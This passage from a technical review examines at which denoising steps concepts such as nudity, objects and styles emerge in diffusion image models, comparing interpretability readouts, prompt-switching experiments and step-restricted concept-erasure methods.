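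## Reading a concept's activity from each denoising step

The least intrusive way to look for the window of denoising steps in which a concept appears is to let the model generate an image normally and record what happens at every step. Researchers can inspect the unfinished image, the prompt's contribution to it, or the activations inside the network. They can also train a second network to predict from an unfinished image what the finished one will show. These methods place a concept's appearance at different steps because each measures something different.

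### Unfinished images and saliency maps

The predicted clean image is the easiest place to look for a concept, but in the early steps it is usually too blurry to show anything recognisable. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for several men walking on dirt in front of palm trees. At the first step, the predicted clean image showed no trace of the men or the trees, but the network's activations already indicated roughly where they would be. A concept's absence from an early prediction is therefore weak evidence that the concept is inactive.

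Saliency maps are heat maps of the regions that matter most to a network's output. *Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) adapts two kinds of saliency map from image classifiers to diffusion models. The first, DF-RISE, hides random parts of the noisy state, runs the U-Net on the masked and unmasked versions, and measures how similar the two outputs are. If the output barely changes, the visible parts must have contained most of the information the output depends on. The heat map is the sum of many masks, each weighted by this similarity. The second, DF-CAM, uses gradients and activations inside the U-Net to show where the network responds to concepts in the prompt.

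Park and colleagues report that the network first restores the regions that carry the picture's meaning, such as the head or outline of an object, and then finer details. This agrees with the general order that theory predicts, but a DF-RISE map doesn't identify which concept is present. It could show that the region around a church matters without showing whether the network is drawing a church or a barn. Masking also produces inputs unlike the noisy images the network was trained on, so the mask itself may cause part of the change in output.

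### Attention maps

Cross-attention gives a more direct link to the prompt. One word's attention weights across all image locations form a grid that shows where a layer uses that word at a given step. According to Tinaz and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used cross-attention layers this way to map the concepts in a prompt.

Cross-attention maps show how strongly each location selects a word, but the layer's output also depends on the word's value vector. If an erasure edit changes only the value matrix $W_V$, a layer that receives the same input produces the same map as before, even if "church" now has the value vector for "barn". There is also no map for a concept that the prompt doesn't mention, which is a serious limitation when checking for nudity, because it can appear in an image without being named in the prompt.

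### Concept energy

Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, measure the contribution itself. A cross-attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel with separate matrices. For each head $h$, the researchers multiply the value matrix by the output matrix that follows it. The product, $W_{OV}^{(h)}$, converts a word's vector directly into what the head can add to the image features. They then split it by singular value decomposition:

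$$W_{OV}^{(h)}=\sum_i \sigma_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf{u}_i^{(h)}\big(\mathbf{v}_i^{(h)}\big)^{\top}$$

Each term takes the part of the word's vector that lies along the direction $\mathbf{u}_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the image features along the direction $\mathbf{v}_i$.

To isolate a concept, the researchers compare two prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "A photo of a woman" ($p_b$) and "A photo of a nude woman" ($p_c$). At each step $t$ they record the cross-attention output $\Delta\mathbf{x}_t$ for both prompts. They subtract one from the other, average the difference over the $N$ image locations, and measure how much of it lies along each direction:

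$$\delta_i^{(h)}(t)=\left|\left\langle \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\Delta\mathbf{x}_t(p_c)-\Delta\mathbf{x}_t(p_b)\big]_n,\;\mathbf{v}_i^{(h)}\right\rangle\right|$$

After averaging this quantity over several prompt pairs to get $\bar\delta_i^{(h)}(t)$, they combine all directions into a single number, the concept energy:

$$E_c(t)=\sqrt{\sum_{h,i}\big(\bar\delta_i^{(h)}(t)\big)^2}$$

The last calculation summarises when the energy occurs. Dividing $E_c(t)$ by its total over all steps gives each step's share, $P_c(t)$. Bandara and colleagues call the centre of mass of these shares, $\sum_t t\,P_c(t)$, the Spectral Persistence Index. They count $t$ from the start of generation, so a higher value means that the concept stays active for longer. If the energies at steps 0 to 3 were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the index would be 1.

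They applied this to 36 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 30 steps and six prompt pairs per concept. Twelve concepts were what they call content (including nudity, gore, weapons and drug use), twelve were objects (including churches, cars and dogs), and twelve were styles (including Van Gogh, watercolour and pixel art). Energy fell fastest for content, more slowly for objects and slowest for styles. They found the same order in SDXL, a larger model in the Stable Diffusion family:

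| Model and category | Step by which 50% of the energy has occurred | Step by which 90% has occurred | Centre of mass (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, content | 4.2 | 13.6 | 7.4 ± 0.6 |
| SD 1.4, objects | 6.3 | 18.1 | 9.6 ± 0.7 |
| SD 1.4, styles | 8.7 | 22.4 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| SDXL, content | 5.2 | 14.9 | 8.0 ± 0.6 |
| SDXL, objects | 7.2 | 19.6 | 10.1 ± 0.8 |
| SDXL, styles | 9.9 | 23.2 | 12.9 ± 1.1 |

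Bandara and colleagues conclude that the order depends on the type of concept rather than on the model's architecture. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, since SDXL is also a U-Net with cross-attention.

The category averages are also a poor guide to individual concepts. With twelve concepts per category, a standard error of 0.6 implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 steps among the content concepts, nearly as large as the 2.2-step gap between the content and object averages. Nudity seems to last longer than the average for its category. In the paper's breakdown by period, about 43% of its energy falls in the first five steps, 23% in the next five, 22% in the ten after that and 12% in the last ten. By interpolation, it reaches the halfway point at about step 6.5, which is closer to the average for objects than to the average for content. The choice of which steps to test for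 nudity should therefore be based on nudity's own profile.

Does the decline in energy reflect the concept, or does cross-attention simply have less effect on everything as the image becomes cleaner? To check, Bandara and colleagues inserted individual words into the prompts. For each word $w$, they measured how well the resulting change in the text encoding, $\Delta c_w$, matches the directions active at each step:

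$$A_w(t)=\sum_{h,i}\big|\langle\Delta c_w,\mathbf{u}_i^{(h)}\rangle\big|\,\sigma_i^{(h)}\,\bar\delta_i^{(h)}(t)$$

The researchers then subtracted the average score of unrelated words such as "algorithm" and "philosophy". Scores for concept words such as "nude" started high and fell towards zero, while scores for unrelated words stayed near zero throughout. The researchers take this to confirm that the decline is specific to the concept.

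The control shows only that the active directions match the concept's words, not why their activity declines. Suppose "nude" scores 10 at the first step and "algorithm" scores 2, a difference of 8. If every $\bar\delta_i$ then falls to a quarter of its value for reasons unrelated to nudity, the scores become 2.5 and 0.5, and the difference falls to 2. The curve would still decline towards zero. Dividing one score by the other, instead of subtracting, would have cancelled a decline shared by both.

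Another measurement in the paper is better evidence that cross-attention does not simply fade as a whole. Bandara and colleagues used a concept's main directions to split the cross-attention output into a part aligned with the concept and a remainder. During generation, the squared size of the remainder had a standard deviation of only 9.4% of its mean on average, compared with 67.1% for the concept energy. If all of cross-attention were fading, the remainder should fade too. A general decline would also not easily explain why styles and content fade at different rates.

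A concept can remain in the image even when its energy is low late in generation, because the measure covers only what the cross-attention layers add when the prompt names the concept. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a nude image kept developing after they had removed the prompt. Energy therefore tracks the prompt's influence on the concept, which makes it useful for timing an intervention. Bandara and colleagues use it to set the strength of an erasure method at each step.

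Two details of the calculation limit how precisely it can locate a concept. It averages over the image, which cancels any change that strengthens a direction in one place and weakens it equally in another, so the measure can miss changes in layout. It also projects the combined output of all heads onto each head's directions, so it can attribute the same change to several heads with similar directions. The top five of 128 heads account for 18% to 23% of the total contribution, well above the 3.9% expected if all heads contributed equally, but because of this overlap, the result doesn't prove that those five heads produced the effect.

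### Sparse autoencoders

Concept energy requires a researcher to choose a concept and write prompts for it in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead trained to find recurring patterns in the activations without labels. SAEs are based on the assumption that a network represents far more concepts than it has activation values by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time.

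In Stable Diffusion, the activations at one image location form a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of 1,280 numbers in the layers that researchers usually study. The SAE of Tinaz and colleagues converts this vector into a much longer list of features, $\mathbf{z}$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}))\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

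ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Training reduces the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Since the SAE can use only a few features at a time, it reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ best when each feature's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, corresponds to something that occurs often. A second loss term trains features that have been inactive for a long time to reconstruct the remaining error, so that they become useful.

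Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs with 5,120 features, and $k$ set to 10 or 20, on activations from 200,000 prompts. The activations came from three cross-attention blocks in or next to the U-Net's bottleneck, its lowest-resolution part. They trained a separate SAE for the first, middle and last steps of a 50-step run, so feature 1,722 at the first step has no built-in connection to feature 1,722 at the middle step. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained each SAE, with 20,480 features and $k=32$, on activations from all 50 steps, so they could follow the same feature through a whole generation.

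A trained SAE gives numbered features that must then be named. Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used detection and segmentation software to outline the objects. They labelled a feature with an object's name if the area where the feature was active matched the object's outline, using an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

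They then used the labels to predict the layout of new images. For each location, they took the most active features, averaged the word embeddings of their labels, and compared the average with a noun from the prompt. Locations with high similarity formed the predicted outline of that object. Over 5,000 new prompts, outlines predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 41% of their areas. Accuracy increased until about the middle of generation and then levelled off, partly because the software's own outlines became the limiting factor. The features also became more specific. In one image, the predicted outline for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last step, probably because more specific features were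 the most active there.

With deterministic sampling, the prompt and starting noise fix the finished image, so information about its layout must already be present in some form when the image is still pure noise. It is surprising that such a simple method can read some of it from the model's activations. Coarse layout was readable at the first step even from the unconditional half of the network's computation, which had received the noise but not the prompt. Either the noise favours certain places for objects, or part of the score comes from where objects usually appear in pictures. A comparison with outlines drawn at typical positions would help to separate these explanations.

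Cywiński and Deja looked at how strongly features are tied to particular concepts over time. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 20 objects and 50 styles. For feature $i$, step $t$ and concept $c$, their score is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{score}(i,t,c)=\frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

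where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation, $D_c$ is data containing the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ is data without it. A feature that makes up 5% of all activation for churches and 0.1% for everything else scores 0.049. Most scores are close to zero. The highest ones fall as generation proceeds, which Cywiński and Deja interpret as many features being relevant to a concept early on and only a few remaining so later.

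A second test seems to suggest the opposite, that styles become readable later than objects. Cywiński and Deja used the features to classify what the model was generating, based on the labels of the five most similar examples at the same step. With all features, accuracy for objects rose as generation proceeded, but accuracy for styles began to rise only at about step 30 of 100.

The two results are compatible because this test used only unconditional activations, to exclude the text. At the first step these activations depend on pure noise, so they cannot reveal which object the prompt names. They become informative only as the prompt changes the image over the following steps. Cywiński and Deja trained their SAEs only on text-conditioned activations, so their early scores may largely reflect the prompt. A readout needs to distinguish a concept named in the prompt from one forming in the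 image, because an erased model may still receive the word "church" without ever generating a church.

The classifier was accurate at most steps using about two selected features per object. With the same number of random features, it was less accurate but still clearly better than guessing. Features that the score doesn't select therefore also carry information about an object, so inactivity in the few selected features doesn't rule the object out.

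SAEs also fail to capture part of the activations. With $k=20$, Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained between 45% and 65% of the variance in text-conditioned activations, depending on the layer and step. The unexplained part could also contain a concept. Cywiński and Deja's SAEs explained about 80%, but an accurate reconstruction isn't necessarily a meaningful one. At the first step, Tinaz and colleagues reconstructed unconditional activations more accurately than text-conditioned ones, yet the unconditional ones predicted layout less well. Some of their features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed, and probably served only to reduce the reconstruction error.

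The SAE's training data also needs to cover the concept. Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, then used its features to suppress each style. Suppression worked in 99.8% of cases for the styles in the training set and 51.0% for the others. An SAE that has rarely encountered a concept may have no clean feature for it, so researchers who use SAEs to audit erased models need to check this first.

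### Classifiers for noisy images

A classifier can be trained directly on unfinished images to predict what the final image will contain. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) trained one, called the critic, for the reinforcement learning erasure method in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*. Another classifier gives each finished image a higher reward the lower the probability it assigns to the unwanted concept. The critic predicts that reward from an unfinished image, so the method does not have to treat all 50 steps of a trajectory as equally responsible for the result.

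The critic passes the noisy latent through Stable Diffusion's decoder and feeds the resulting noisy picture to CLIP's image encoder, which has a small prediction layer on top. The critic also receives the timestep, which it uses to rescale and shift the values inside the network, so it can interpret the same pattern differently at different noise levels. For example, a faint vertical edge means little in the earliest steps but may well be part of a tower near the end.

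Vysotskyi and colleagues tested whether giving the critic the timestep helps it identify which of 20 object classes the finished image will show. They drew test images evenly from all steps. The critic's accuracy rose from 29.75% without the timestep to 43.25% with it, and its precision, averaged over the classes, rose from 34.47% to 58.52%. Guessing among 20 equally common classes would be right 5% of the time.

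Objects are therefore partly readable from unfinished images, but these averages don't show at which steps. A critic whose predictions were random during the first 60% of generation and always correct afterwards would score about 43%, as would one with moderate accuracy throughout. Vysotskyi and colleagues suggest that timestep information helps particularly in the early steps. This is plausible, but confirming it would require results for each step.

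A classifier may have low accuracy at a given denoising step because it is poor or because the outcome is not yet determined. In the two-component example of churches and barns, even the best possible classifier would often be wrong before the end of the critical window. A classifier's accuracy at a given step is therefore a lower limit on how much the state reveals about the final image.

Vysotskyi and colleagues kept training the critic while they edited the diffusion model, because the edit changes the unfinished images that the critic evaluates. Anyone checking an erased model faces the same problem. A classifier or SAE trained on the original model may give a low reading only because the erased model's activations or noisy images look different. A fairer test would first confirm that the classifier or SAE still detects the concept in the erased model's unfinished images that go on to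 show it, if there are any, and still detects other concepts that the edit was meant to preserve.

### Readable concepts that no longer respond

All these readouts are correlational. A feature may be active whenever a church appears without helping to produce it. Tinaz and colleagues tested whether the features they had read affect the image by changing them. To move an object into one quarter of the image, they added the directions of its features at locations in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They then used segmentation software to locate the object in the finished image. They tried each of ten objects in all four quarters, so the success rate expected by chance was 25%.

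They also tried to change the style of 1,000 images by adding the direction of a single style feature everywhere. They counted an edit as a success if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the intended style at all. They used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, to check how much else had changed.

| Stage of generation | Object in the intended quarter | Image closer to the intended style | Visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
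|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Layout features clearly have a causal role in the early steps. By the last step, they predict the layout very well, but changing them no longer moves anything in the image, so the step at which a concept is easiest to read may be the wrong one for editing it. Both the measurements and the images suggest that style edits work later, in the middle steps. Early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the style, middle edits changed the style and kept the layout, and late edits affected only small texture details.

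The comparison between stages isn't entirely even, because Tinaz and colleagues used a strength setting of 4,000 for layout edits in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late one. Some of the drop from 80% to 35% could therefore come from the weaker setting. But the edits failed in the late stage even though the setting was higher than in the middle, which suggests that timing matters too.

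They suspect that the early edits had to be so strong because information can bypass the edited layer. The U-Net's skip connections carry activations past its bottleneck, and guidance also uses an unconditional prediction that the edit didn't change. These other routes can also mislead someone who only reads activations. A concept may be readable in a layer that the rest of the network barely uses, or absent from that layer and still reach the image by another route.

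## Changing the prompt partway through generation

A researcher starts generation with one prompt, switches to another at a chosen step, and checks whether the finished image follows the new prompt. If it does, the outcome was not yet fixed at that step. Changing the prompt affects every route by which text enters the model, whereas an edit to one layer's activations can miss other routes by which a concept reaches the image.

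### Inserting a concept

Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned this idea into a measurement called Prompt-Conditioned Intervention, or PCI. It needs no training and no access to activations. A base prompt $P_b$, such as "a realistic photo of a person", leaves the concept out, and a concept prompt $P_c$, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", adds it. The model denoises with the base prompt until timestep $t_s$ and then finishes the image with the concept prompt:

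$$x_{t_s}=\text{Denoise}(x_T,P_b),\qquad x_0=\text{Denoise}(x_{t_s},P_c)$$

Concept insertion success (CIS) is the share of runs in which the finished image shows the concept. Repeating the experiment with the prompt switched at each step in turn gives a curve of CIS against the switch step.

The curve would mean little if the concept appeared without being prompted. Models often add things the prompt doesn't mention, such as glasses on a face or mountains in a landscape. Görgün and colleagues therefore generate an image from each starting noise with the base prompt alone, and discard the noise if the concept appears. If too few starting noises remain, they also use the concept as a negative prompt during the base run. Negative prompts alone did not reliably keep the concept out, but combining them with this filtering worked better.

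An insertion curve therefore describes only trajectories that were heading towards an image without the concept. Such trajectories are unusual for something as common as mountains in landscapes, and the negative prompt may push them even further from the concept. Insertion could then look harder than it would be in an average run.

The researchers check whether the concept is present by asking Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, a yes-or-no question. For accessories, for example, they ask whether the person in the image is wearing glasses. Three other judge models gave closely matching curves for animals. For abstract words such as "elegant", the smallest judge accepted fewer images than the others, but its curves had a similar shape. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on errors specific to one judge, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all the judges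 share.

To check how many runs were needed, Görgün and colleagues ran 1,000 starting noises for selected concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. Increasing the sample size beyond 100 made few additional curves stable. They also tested five wordings of the same base prompt, which shifted the curves slightly up or down but left their timing much the same.

To summarise a curve, they rescale the timestep to $\tau=t/1000$, which falls from 1 to 0 during generation, so a large $\tau$ means an early step. If $C(\tau)$ is the insertion success, the crossing for a level $q$ is

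$$\tau_q=\min\{\tau: C(\tau)\ge q\}$$

$\tau_q$ is the latest point in generation at which switching the prompt still succeeds in at least a share $q$ of runs. The researchers compute $\tau_{50}$ and $\tau_{70}$ and use the distance between them, $W=\tau_{70}-\tau_{50}$, to measure how abruptly the concept becomes fixed.

Suppose the concept is glasses, the model takes 50 steps, and 100 starting noises give the following invented counts:

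| Steps completed before the switch | $\tau$ | Images with glasses, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 97 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 90 |
| 21 | 0.58 | 70 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 57 |
| 27 | 0.46 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 38 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 5 |

Görgün and colleagues found averages of $\tau_{70}=0.58$ and $\tau_{50}=0.46$ for accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the width $W$ is 0.12, or six steps. With 100 runs, a count of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60% by Wilson's method, which the researchers use. The curve falls by about three percentage points per step in this range, so the 50% crossing is uncertain by about three steps in either direction. A complete curve takes 5,000 images for one concept in one setting, and the researchers list running time as a limitation.

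The crossings also depend on how well the model can draw the concept. In the test with abstract words, "art" and "creative" started at a success rate of only about 80%. A concept that starts there reaches the 70% line after losing just an eighth of its initial success rate, so it crosses early even if timing affects it no more than it affects other concepts.

### Which concepts lock in early

Görgün and colleagues studied concepts for people, objects, clothing, actions, materials, colours, settings and styles, and placed each concept in eight contexts, which gave roughly 800 concept descriptions. They compared five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which use U-Nets; PixArt-alpha, a diffusion model that uses a transformer; and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, two rectified-flow models, which learn to move from noise to image along nearly straight paths.

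Style, time of day, weather, season and colour locked in earliest in all five models. Gender and age group followed around the middle of generation. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity tended to remain insertable for longer than other demographic features. Among human features, accessories usually remained insertable longest:

| Model | 70% of insertions of accessories succeed until | 50% succeed until |
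|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | $\tau=0.58$ (42% complete) | $\tau=0.46$ (54% complete) |
| SDXL | $\tau=0.53$ (47% complete) | $\tau=0.41$ (59% complete) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | $\tau=0.62$ (38% complete) | $\tau=0.53$ (47% complete) |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, most human features are fixed much earlier than accessories. Physical traits cross the 50% line at $\tau=0.69$, when generation is 31% complete. In general, the rectified-flow models fixed features earlier and more abruptly than the diffusion models.

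This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rectified flow. The researchers kept the schedule and guidance settings released with each Stable Diffusion model, so at $\tau=0.5$ the states of two models may contain quite different amounts of noise.

Other work on recent models also points to early commitment. *CAST* (2026) uses CLIP to track how well the predicted clean image matches the prompt. The match rises steeply, then levels off after about 11% of generation in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, when the main layout is already visible. This plateau doesn't show that a new prompt would fail from then on, and the PCI results suggest that many details can still change. *DifFRACT* (2026) gives causal examples from FLUX.1-schnell, which needs only four steps. Suppressing features in the part of the network that processes text changed the image when done in the first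 two steps, but not in the last two.

When a concept locks in varies widely between contexts, which category averages don't show. In SDXL, a baby could be added later to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene, while the reverse was true for a teenager. Medical scrubs locked in earlier on a street than in a hospital. Görgün and colleagues conclude that unusual combinations need an earlier switch, which fits the theoretical point that rarer concepts start with lower odds. Anyone who wants to know when "church" locks in should therefore measure it in several scenes.

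Insertion success also does not measure how much the rest of the picture changes. The researchers tested this on 88 pairs of prompts with 20 starting noises each. The CLIP similarity between the base image and the edited one was 0.93 when they switched prompts late in generation, at $\tau_{30}$, and 0.77 when they switched early, at $\tau_{90}$. Much of the success at early steps comes from making a substantially different picture, so they recommend switching between $\tau_{70}$ and $\tau_{50}$ for edits that should preserve the original.

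### Removing a concept

Concept deletion success (CDS) uses the two prompts in reverse order. The model starts with "an old person" and switches to "a person", and the judge checks whether the person in the finished image is still old. Deletion is closer to erasure than insertion is, because it removes a concept. Görgün and colleagues define the score as the probability that the concept disappears, but elsewhere they interpret low values as successful removal, so readers of their curves need to check whether high or low values mean success.

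In their examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, deletion stopped working considerably earlier than insertion. They treat deletion as a secondary measure because they find the curves hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, starting with the concept prompt primes the trajectory toward the concept from the first step. Second, switching between opposites, such as night and morning, behaves differently from switching between a concept and its absence.

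Another explanation is that the neutral prompt, "a person", doesn't exclude an old person, so even an ideal network would keep one that the state already clearly shows. By contrast, the prompt "an old person" limits an ideal network to images of old people, so in principle it should produce one however late the prompt is introduced. Trained networks fail at this, probably because they are trained on noisy images with matching captions, and a late switch gives them a state and a prompt that don't match.

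Deletion therefore comes closer to the theory's critical window, which concerns what the state already contains. Insertion measures how long a new prompt can still override that state in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues in effect ran a deletion test when they dropped a nudity prompt after five steps, and the deletion failed to remove the nudity.

Erasure methods such as ESD steer away from the concept, much as a negative prompt does, rather than falling back to a neutral prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that negative prompts begin to take effect markedly later than ordinary prompts, and that applying them too early can distort the structure of the image. A deletion curve measured with a neutral prompt therefore may not show when steering away from the concept would work.

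### Windows with two ends

*SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt switching to choose training steps for an erasure method. In its two Stable Diffusion examples, replacing "green apple" with "red apple" after only five steps left the apple green, but replacing "fox" with "dog" halfway through a 30-step run still produced a dog.

A colour can lock in before a species because the colour of an apple covers a large area, while a fox and a dog share most of their outline. Very different images diverge early in denoising and similar ones diverge late, as we would expect from the example of churches and barns. A difference in colour can be large in this sense even when it means little to us. The timing of a replacement depends on both the old concept and the new one.

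A PCI crossing marks only when a switch becomes too late. Mola and colleagues also looked for the other end of the window, the point before which it makes no difference which of the two prompts the model receives. For pairs of faces, they found these windows:

| Original and replacement | Timesteps | Share of generation complete |
|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie, Vin Diesel | 900 to 300 | 10% to 70% |
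| George W. Bush, Michael Jackson | 850 to 300 | 15% to 70% |
| Colin Powell, Barack Obama | 650 to 100 | 35% to 90% |
| Angelina Jolie, Jennifer Lopez | 600 to 100 | 40% to 90% |

The two less similar pairs diverge earlier, which Mola and colleagues attribute to the need to change the overall structure of the image. Four pairs are too few to establish a rule, and someone still has to decide which person the finished face resembles, a task for which the researchers note that CLIP is not always reliable. They also tried comparing the cross-attention maps of the two prompts, but many images have their subject in the centre, so the maps looked too similar to be useful.

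### Disturbing a single step

A prompt switch affects every step from the switch to the end of generation. Liu, Wang and Cui (2026), in *Interpretable Concept Evolution Flow in Diffusion Models*, keep the same prompt and disturb only one step by setting its unconditional noise prediction to zero. The model then finishes normally. Repeating this at different steps gives a series of finished images, which they call a concept evolution flow. Finished images are much easier to interpret than unfinished ones, and the researchers can analyse them with CLIP and with Grounded-SAM2, a system that finds and outlines objects.

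Rearranging the guidance formula shows what this does:

$$\tilde\epsilon=s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-(s-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

At $s=7.5$, the conditional prediction has a weight of 7.5 and the unconditional prediction has a weight of $-6.5$. Both estimate the same noise, so their weighted sum is normally about the size of one prediction. Without the unconditional term, the sampler subtracts roughly 7.5 times the usual amount of noise in that step. The remaining steps must then produce an image from the result.

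Liu and colleagues report that coarse features emerge before fine ones, which agrees with other evidence. They also found transient concepts, which appear in the images when the perturbation is applied at certain steps but are absent from the normal result. They interpret the method as exposing general structures that guidance ordinarily suppresses. However, the disturbance is so large that some transient concepts may result from the network processing an abnormal state. The method shows that the model can reach these concepts from a disturbed trajectory, but not that they are active in an undisturbed one.

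### Why style can lock in early and stay active late

The PCI results seem to contradict the spectral measurements of Bandara and colleagues, in which the prompt's contribution lasted longest for styles. In Görgün and colleagues' experiments, style was among the first things to become fixed. For an SDXL prompt about a bowl of fruit, the success rate for inserting a style fell to zero by about the middle of generation, although for a kitchen interior, styles could still be inserted later than that.

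The size of the spectral effect resolves part of the conflict. Even for styles, half of the energy occurs in the first third of generation, so style is active late only compared with other concepts.

The rest disappears because the last step at which a concept can be inserted need not be the last step at which it is active. Suppose a prompt contributes to a style and to an object in a run of four steps, and each needs a certain total contribution to appear in the finished image:

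| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Object | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A prompt that names the style from step 1 contributes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is just enough. If the prompt names the style only from step 2, it contributes 2 + 1 = 3, and the insertion fails. The object can still be inserted at step 2, because its remaining contribution of 2 is enough. The style therefore has to be inserted earlier than the object, even though the style stays active longer. Contributions in a real model don't simply add up, and a late switch would change their sizes, but the example shows that the two findings are compatible.

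A style plausibly needs a larger total than an accessory because it has to change the whole image rather than a small part of it. The late contributions would then refine a style that is already there. Experiments with other kinds of intervention fit this explanation reasonably well. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) gave the model a reference image during selected periods of generation. Style entered mainly at intermediate steps, and during the last 300 timesteps the reference image tended to add texture and fine details.

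Those intermediate steps are still somewhat later than the PCI results would suggest, and the best time for Tinaz and colleagues' style edits was too. Different criteria for success explain at least some of this. Tinaz and colleagues counted any increase in similarity to the intended style, while the judge in PCI has to recognise the style outright. A photograph can become slightly more like a sketch without being recognisable as one. PCI also used broad styles such as sketch, painting and realistic, whereas Bandara and colleagues included individual artists, so the early crossing for style may not apply to an artist such as Van Gogh.

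### Prompt switching and erased models

These experiments leave the model's weights unchanged. They show when the original model responds to a prompt, but they don't show what an erasure edit has done to the model.

If the concept appears when PCI switches the prompt of an erased model at any step, the erasure has failed for that combination of state and prompt. If the curve stays near zero, the model may have lost the concept or may only avoid it, because the switch introduces the concept through the prompt, and an edit such as ESD blocks this route. A deletion test should have nothing to delete, because the erased model's first steps are supposed to steer away from the concept.

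A deletion curve from the original model is still a useful baseline for tests that give an erased model a half-finished image. Suppose the original model starts 100 images of churches, switches to a neutral prompt after step 20, and finishes 95 of them as churches. If the erased model continues from the same 100 half-finished images with the same neutral prompt and finishes only 40 as churches, the edit accounts for the difference. Without the baseline, the neutral prompt alone might explain the missing churches.

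## Erasing a concept at only some of the steps

Several erasure methods train a model to avoid a concept only at selected denoising steps, in the hope of doing less damage. Their results can also serve as experiments on timing, because if an edit that acts only at certain steps removes a concept, those steps must matter to that concept. But a diffusion model uses the same weights at every step, so training it on some steps can also change what it does at the others.

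### One method trained on three ranges of steps

Zhang and colleagues, who developed KSCU, ran the most direct comparison. They used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, training once on all steps, once on the last 70% and once on the first 70%.

To measure erasure, they generated images from 931 prompts labelled as sexual in I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet, a nudity detector, found 575 exposed regions in the original model's images. If it finds $x$ regions after the edit, the erasure accuracy is $1-x/575$. They also measured attack success, which is how often prompts optimised against the erased model bring nudity back. To measure image quality, they computed FID between real photographs and images generated from 30,000 ordinary captions.

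| Steps on which ESD trained | Erasure accuracy | Attack success | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 | 2,557 s |
| Last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 | 2,072 s |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 | 1,355 s |

Training on the first 70% of the steps erased the most nudity and resisted attacks best, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' frequency account. They argue that the details that define a concept are inaccessible in the early steps and that training there can only distort the image's structure, and they see the FID of 69.7 as confirmation. But if nudity were inaccessible early, training on the first 70% should have erased the least.

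Damage could explain part of that result, because a detector finds fewer body parts in a distorted picture. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the very low attack success against SalUn, another erasure method, to a collapse of the model. SalUn's FID in their test was 67.9, almost the same as that of ESD trained on the first 70%, so the 90.4% is poor evidence for either side.

The high FID doesn't show that early training ruins the images, either, because the run on all steps also trained on the first 70% and its FID was 15.4. The damaged model differs in that its training left out the last 30%. One possible explanation is that training on early steps also changed the network's predictions at late steps, and no late-step training corrected them.

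The two restricted ranges also share many steps. In a 50-step run, the first 70% is steps 1 to 35 and the last 70% is steps 16 to 50, so both include steps 16 to 35. Training on the first 30% and the last 30% would have separated the effects of early and late steps much better. The difference in erasure between all steps and the last 70% is small. About 68 regions remain after training on all steps and 81 after training on the last 70%, and a single image can contain several regions.

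### KSCU's ordered schedule

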